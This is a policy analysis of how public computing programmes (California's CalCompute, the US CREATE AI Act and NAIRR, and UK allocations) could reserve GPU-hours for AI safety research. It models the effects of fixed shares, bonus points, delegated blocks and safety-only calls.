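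CalCompute's purpose is to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Under SB 53, it is meant to do this by supporting research that benefits the public and widening access to computing. The law does not reserve computing time for safety research or give such research priority, although most of the law is about catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft described the cluster as supporting "AI research and safety testing", but the enacted section doesn't mention safety testing. The California Legislature had already used the section's broader wording in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed.

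A consortium of 14 unpaid members will design the cluster. Universities and national laboratories get four seats, technology and AI experts four, labour organisations three, and public-interest groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates three. The consortium's report must estimate the cost, suggest sources of money and recommend how to choose users and projects. In that last recommendation, the consortium could propose reserving a share of the cluster for safety research. The law favours the University of California as host and allows it to accept private donations for the cluster.

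However, the section takes effect only when the Legislature funds it. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, the Legislature has not yet done so, and the consortium can't form until it does. The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the official list of agency reports, shows no filing. A group raising money on Manifund, a site that funds charitable projects, has offered to write the report itself.

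### How the CREATE AI Act lost its safety share

In its January 2023 report, the NAIRR task force made advancing trustworthy AI one of four goals, alongside innovation, a more diverse workforce and greater research capacity. It estimated that the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The goal doesn't specify how many hours of compute reviewers should allocate to trustworthy AI. The U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), a bill drafted soon after the report, would make the resource permanent.

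Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced a new version in March 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) named six topics: privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation and trustworthiness. It gave the programme's managers three instructions about them:

- consider whether a project relates to these topics when deciding who gets computing time
- give "a significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects that focus mainly on them
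- when demand exceeds supply, consider such projects on a priority basis

"A significant percentage" does not specify how much compute is reserved. Either 5% or 40% could qualify, which on a budget of 8 million GPU-hours would be 400,000 or 3.2 million hours. The list of topics also ended with "other topics that demonstrate that a project is in the public interest". That includes cancer research, so the managers could have met the share without giving any hours to alignment.

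In June 2026 the House Science Committee replaced the text of H.R. 2385. Its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) neither reserves a share of compute for safety research nor gives that research priority. A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), never included either provision.

| | House bill, March 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House substitute, June 2026 |
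|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related purpose | Testing and evaluating AI systems | None | None |
| Share of computing | "A significant percentage" for safety and related topics | None | None |
| Priority when demand exceeds supply | Yes | No | No |
| Other provisions on safety | Audits of research, user training | None | Review of resources, user training |
| When NSF must establish NAIRR | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of enactment | If it judges the pilot successful |

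The House Science Committee described its substitute as making "conforming and technical changes" and approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. Some of the new wording closely matches the Senate bill, so the committee may have been trying to align the two. Removing a reserved share is more than a technical change, but the committee wasn't hostile to safety research. At the same meeting, it added interpretability research to another of Obernolte's bills, which would write the federal AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

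The Senate sponsors said their bill would also focus on the safety, reliability and trustworthiness of AI, but the bill's text mentions none of the three. They made the claim in Senator Todd Young's press release, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026).

Neither version is law. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) lists the committee vote of 25 June as the last action on the House bill, and lists 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

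NSF is building the permanent programme anyway, through the operations centre described in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). It probably doesn't need an act of Congress to favour safety research, since it made safety the theme of the pilot's first call without one. But NSF later dropped that theme, and a future director could just as easily drop another, whereas a share of compute reserved by law would last until Congress changed it.

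### How large a share?

None of these texts gives a figure. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in Science by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, proposes one for research budgets rather than compute. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and argues that safety research is lagging behind the growth in what AI can do.

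A third of 8 million GPU-hours is about 2.7 million. But the argument applies less well to a public computer, because reserving a third of Isambard-AI would take time partly from dementia research and climate models, while a third of an AI company's research budget would come mostly out of work on making AI more capable.

A promised share of compute may not be delivered. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured to work on aligning superhuman AI. Fortune reported the next year that the team responsible had never received that much. A public programme could guard against this by publishing how many computing hours each research subject receives. Both House texts require annual public reports on NAIRR but don't require that breakdown.

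The comparison below uses an illustrative share of 20%. On a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, that is 1.6 million GPU-hours, nearly seven times the highest estimate for the three main safety studies that used Isambard-AI.

### Four ways to divide 8 million GPU-hours

Suppose a programme has 8 million GPU-hours, as the UK's 2026 open access call did, and every project asks for 200,000, so it can make 40 awards. Eighty projects in medicine, climate and other sciences apply, along with either four or 40 safety projects. Reviewers score the proposals, each group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the top 40 win.

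If safety gets no preference, four safety applicants win about two awards on average, and 40 win about 13. The table compares this with a fixed share, extra points in scoring, a block of time for an expert body, and a call open only to safety projects. Hours that safety applicants don't claim go to the other sciences.

| Instrument | Safety's GPU-hours with 4 applicants | Safety's GPU-hours with 40 applicants |
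|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0.4 million | 2.7 million |
| At least 20% for safety | 0.8 million | 2.7 million |
| Ten extra points for safety | 0.5 million | 3.2 million |
| 20% to an expert body, the rest open to all | 1.9 million | 3.7 million |
| 20% in a safety-only call, with safety excluded from the main call | 0.8 million | 1.6 million |

### A fixed share

Under a fixed share, the programme reserves at least eight of its 40 awards for safety projects. If only four safety projects apply, all of them win, including about two that would otherwise have scored too low. If 40 apply, they win 13 awards on their scores and the reserve makes no difference. A minimum share therefore helps only when safety projects would otherwise win fewer than eight awards, either because few apply or because their proposals score badly.

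If the programme set a pass mark of 50 to exclude weak projects, only about two of the four would qualify, and they would probably have won compute without a reserved share. A reserved share therefore helps a small field only if it accepts some proposals that rank below rejected ones from other fields.

Applicants also have a reason to relabel their work. Suppose the rules reserve the share for "trustworthy AI", and 20 of the 80 science projects can plausibly claim that label. With the four safety projects, 24 would qualify. They would win about 11 awards on their scores alone, so the programme would meet its target of eight without giving safety projects any extra awards. The risk is realistic because six of the 14 American awards sorted earlier counted as trustworthy AI, but only two as safety research.

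The best way to prevent overuse of the safety label is to define it narrowly, based on a project's main research question. Specialists should decide which projects qualify, and the programme should publish the list so that others can object. Some cases would still be borderline, such as the University of Utah's work on compressed models, but a few mistakes matter less than a label that half the applicants can use.

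### Extra points in scoring

With four safety applicants, ten extra points raise the average number of awards they win only slightly, from 1.9 to 2.3. With forty, the number rises from 13 to 16. Extra points leave no compute time idle and help only proposals that were already close to winning. They are easy to add to an existing call, but they don't guarantee that any safety proposal will win.

The priority rule in the 2025 House bill could have been far stronger. If reviewers had ranked every competent safety project ahead of all other projects, 40 safety applicants could have taken all 8 million hours. A points system needs to specify how many points safety projects receive, just as a reserved share needs a stated percentage.

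Bonus points work badly if the reviewers don't understand the field. If reviewers score every safety proposal 20 points too low, the 40 safety applicants win eight awards instead of 13 and lose about 1.1 million GPU-hours. Adding ten points to each safety proposal recovers only half of that. The guaranteed 20% share recovers none of it, because eight awards already meet the target.

Better reviewers would recover all of it without reserving any compute. Applicants to the UK's open access call score one another's proposals, but UKRI could send the safety proposals to outside specialists instead. The field is small, so many specialists will know the applicants, but using reviewers from abroad would reduce conflicts of interest.

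### A block for an expert body

AISI's reservation is a working example of a delegated block. The body that holds the block has its own experiments, so it can use the full 1.6 million GPU-hours regardless of how many outside groups apply. A delegated block gives safety research the most time in both cases, but it also takes the most from other sciences, which lose between five and eight awards.

Independent safety researchers may do worse, because they compete with everyone else for the remaining 6.4 million hours. In that competition, 40 safety applicants win about 11 awards instead of 13. Independent researchers gain overall only if the body with the reserved block shares it, as AISI appears to have done with Geodesic Research. The body chooses which researchers to share it with.

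Reserved time can also go to waste, because nobody can store an unused GPU-hour. A block of 1.6 million hours a year equals 183 chips running continuously. If half of them stood idle for six months, the programme would lose about 400,000 GPU-hours, worth $1.2 million at late-2026 rental prices. Other users could run jobs on the idle chips, provided the system pauses those jobs when the body needs the machine. The body should also publish how many hours it uses, which AISI does not appear to do.

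Another objection is that safety research can make AI more capable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, and companies then used the method to make chatbots more useful. The computing time adds little to this risk. At $3.11 an hour, 1.6 million GPU-hours cost about $5 million, which Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure roughly every hour in the third quarter of 2026.

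The ideas matter more, because a developer with far more chips can copy a published method. An expert body can weigh that risk when it chooses projects and can limit what those projects publish, as AISI does case by case in the Alignment Project. A general panel is less likely to notice the risk. Some alternatives carry the same risk, since the UK's open access call also accepts projects on novel algorithms.

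### A call only for safety projects

A separate call lets safety researchers propose safety work without presenting it as a tool for another science, and the programme can choose reviewers who know the field. It can also bring in new applicants. The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications, although it offered money for salaries and accepted researchers from any country. A call offering only computer time in Britain would attract fewer applications, but probably more than four.

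The rules for the main call matter as much as the size of the reserve. If the programme sends all safety projects to the special call, they can receive at most 1.6 million hours. Forty applicants would then get about 1.1 million fewer hours than with no preference.

Suppose instead that safety projects may enter both calls. If the safety call comes first, it mostly funds strong projects that would have won in the main call, and safety projects' total stays at 2.7 million hours. If it comes second, the strong projects have already won in the main call, so the reserve goes to the next best and safety projects' total rises to 3.7 million hours.

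That gain comes from other subjects. With 40 safety applicants and the safety call held second, medicine, climate and other subjects win about 21 awards instead of 27. The projects that lose awards score around 70, and the safety projects that replace them score around 60. The programme should make this exchange only if those running it think a safety project scoring 60 is worth more to the public than a medical project scoring 70.

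That judgement is easier to defend where general reviewers underrate safety work, or where other subjects have large calls of their own, as they did in the UK's AI for Science competition. A government can also reserve time on new machines, so existing users keep their current hours. If AIRR grows twentyfold by 2030, as DSIT plans, a large safety call would still leave other sciences with far more time than they have now.
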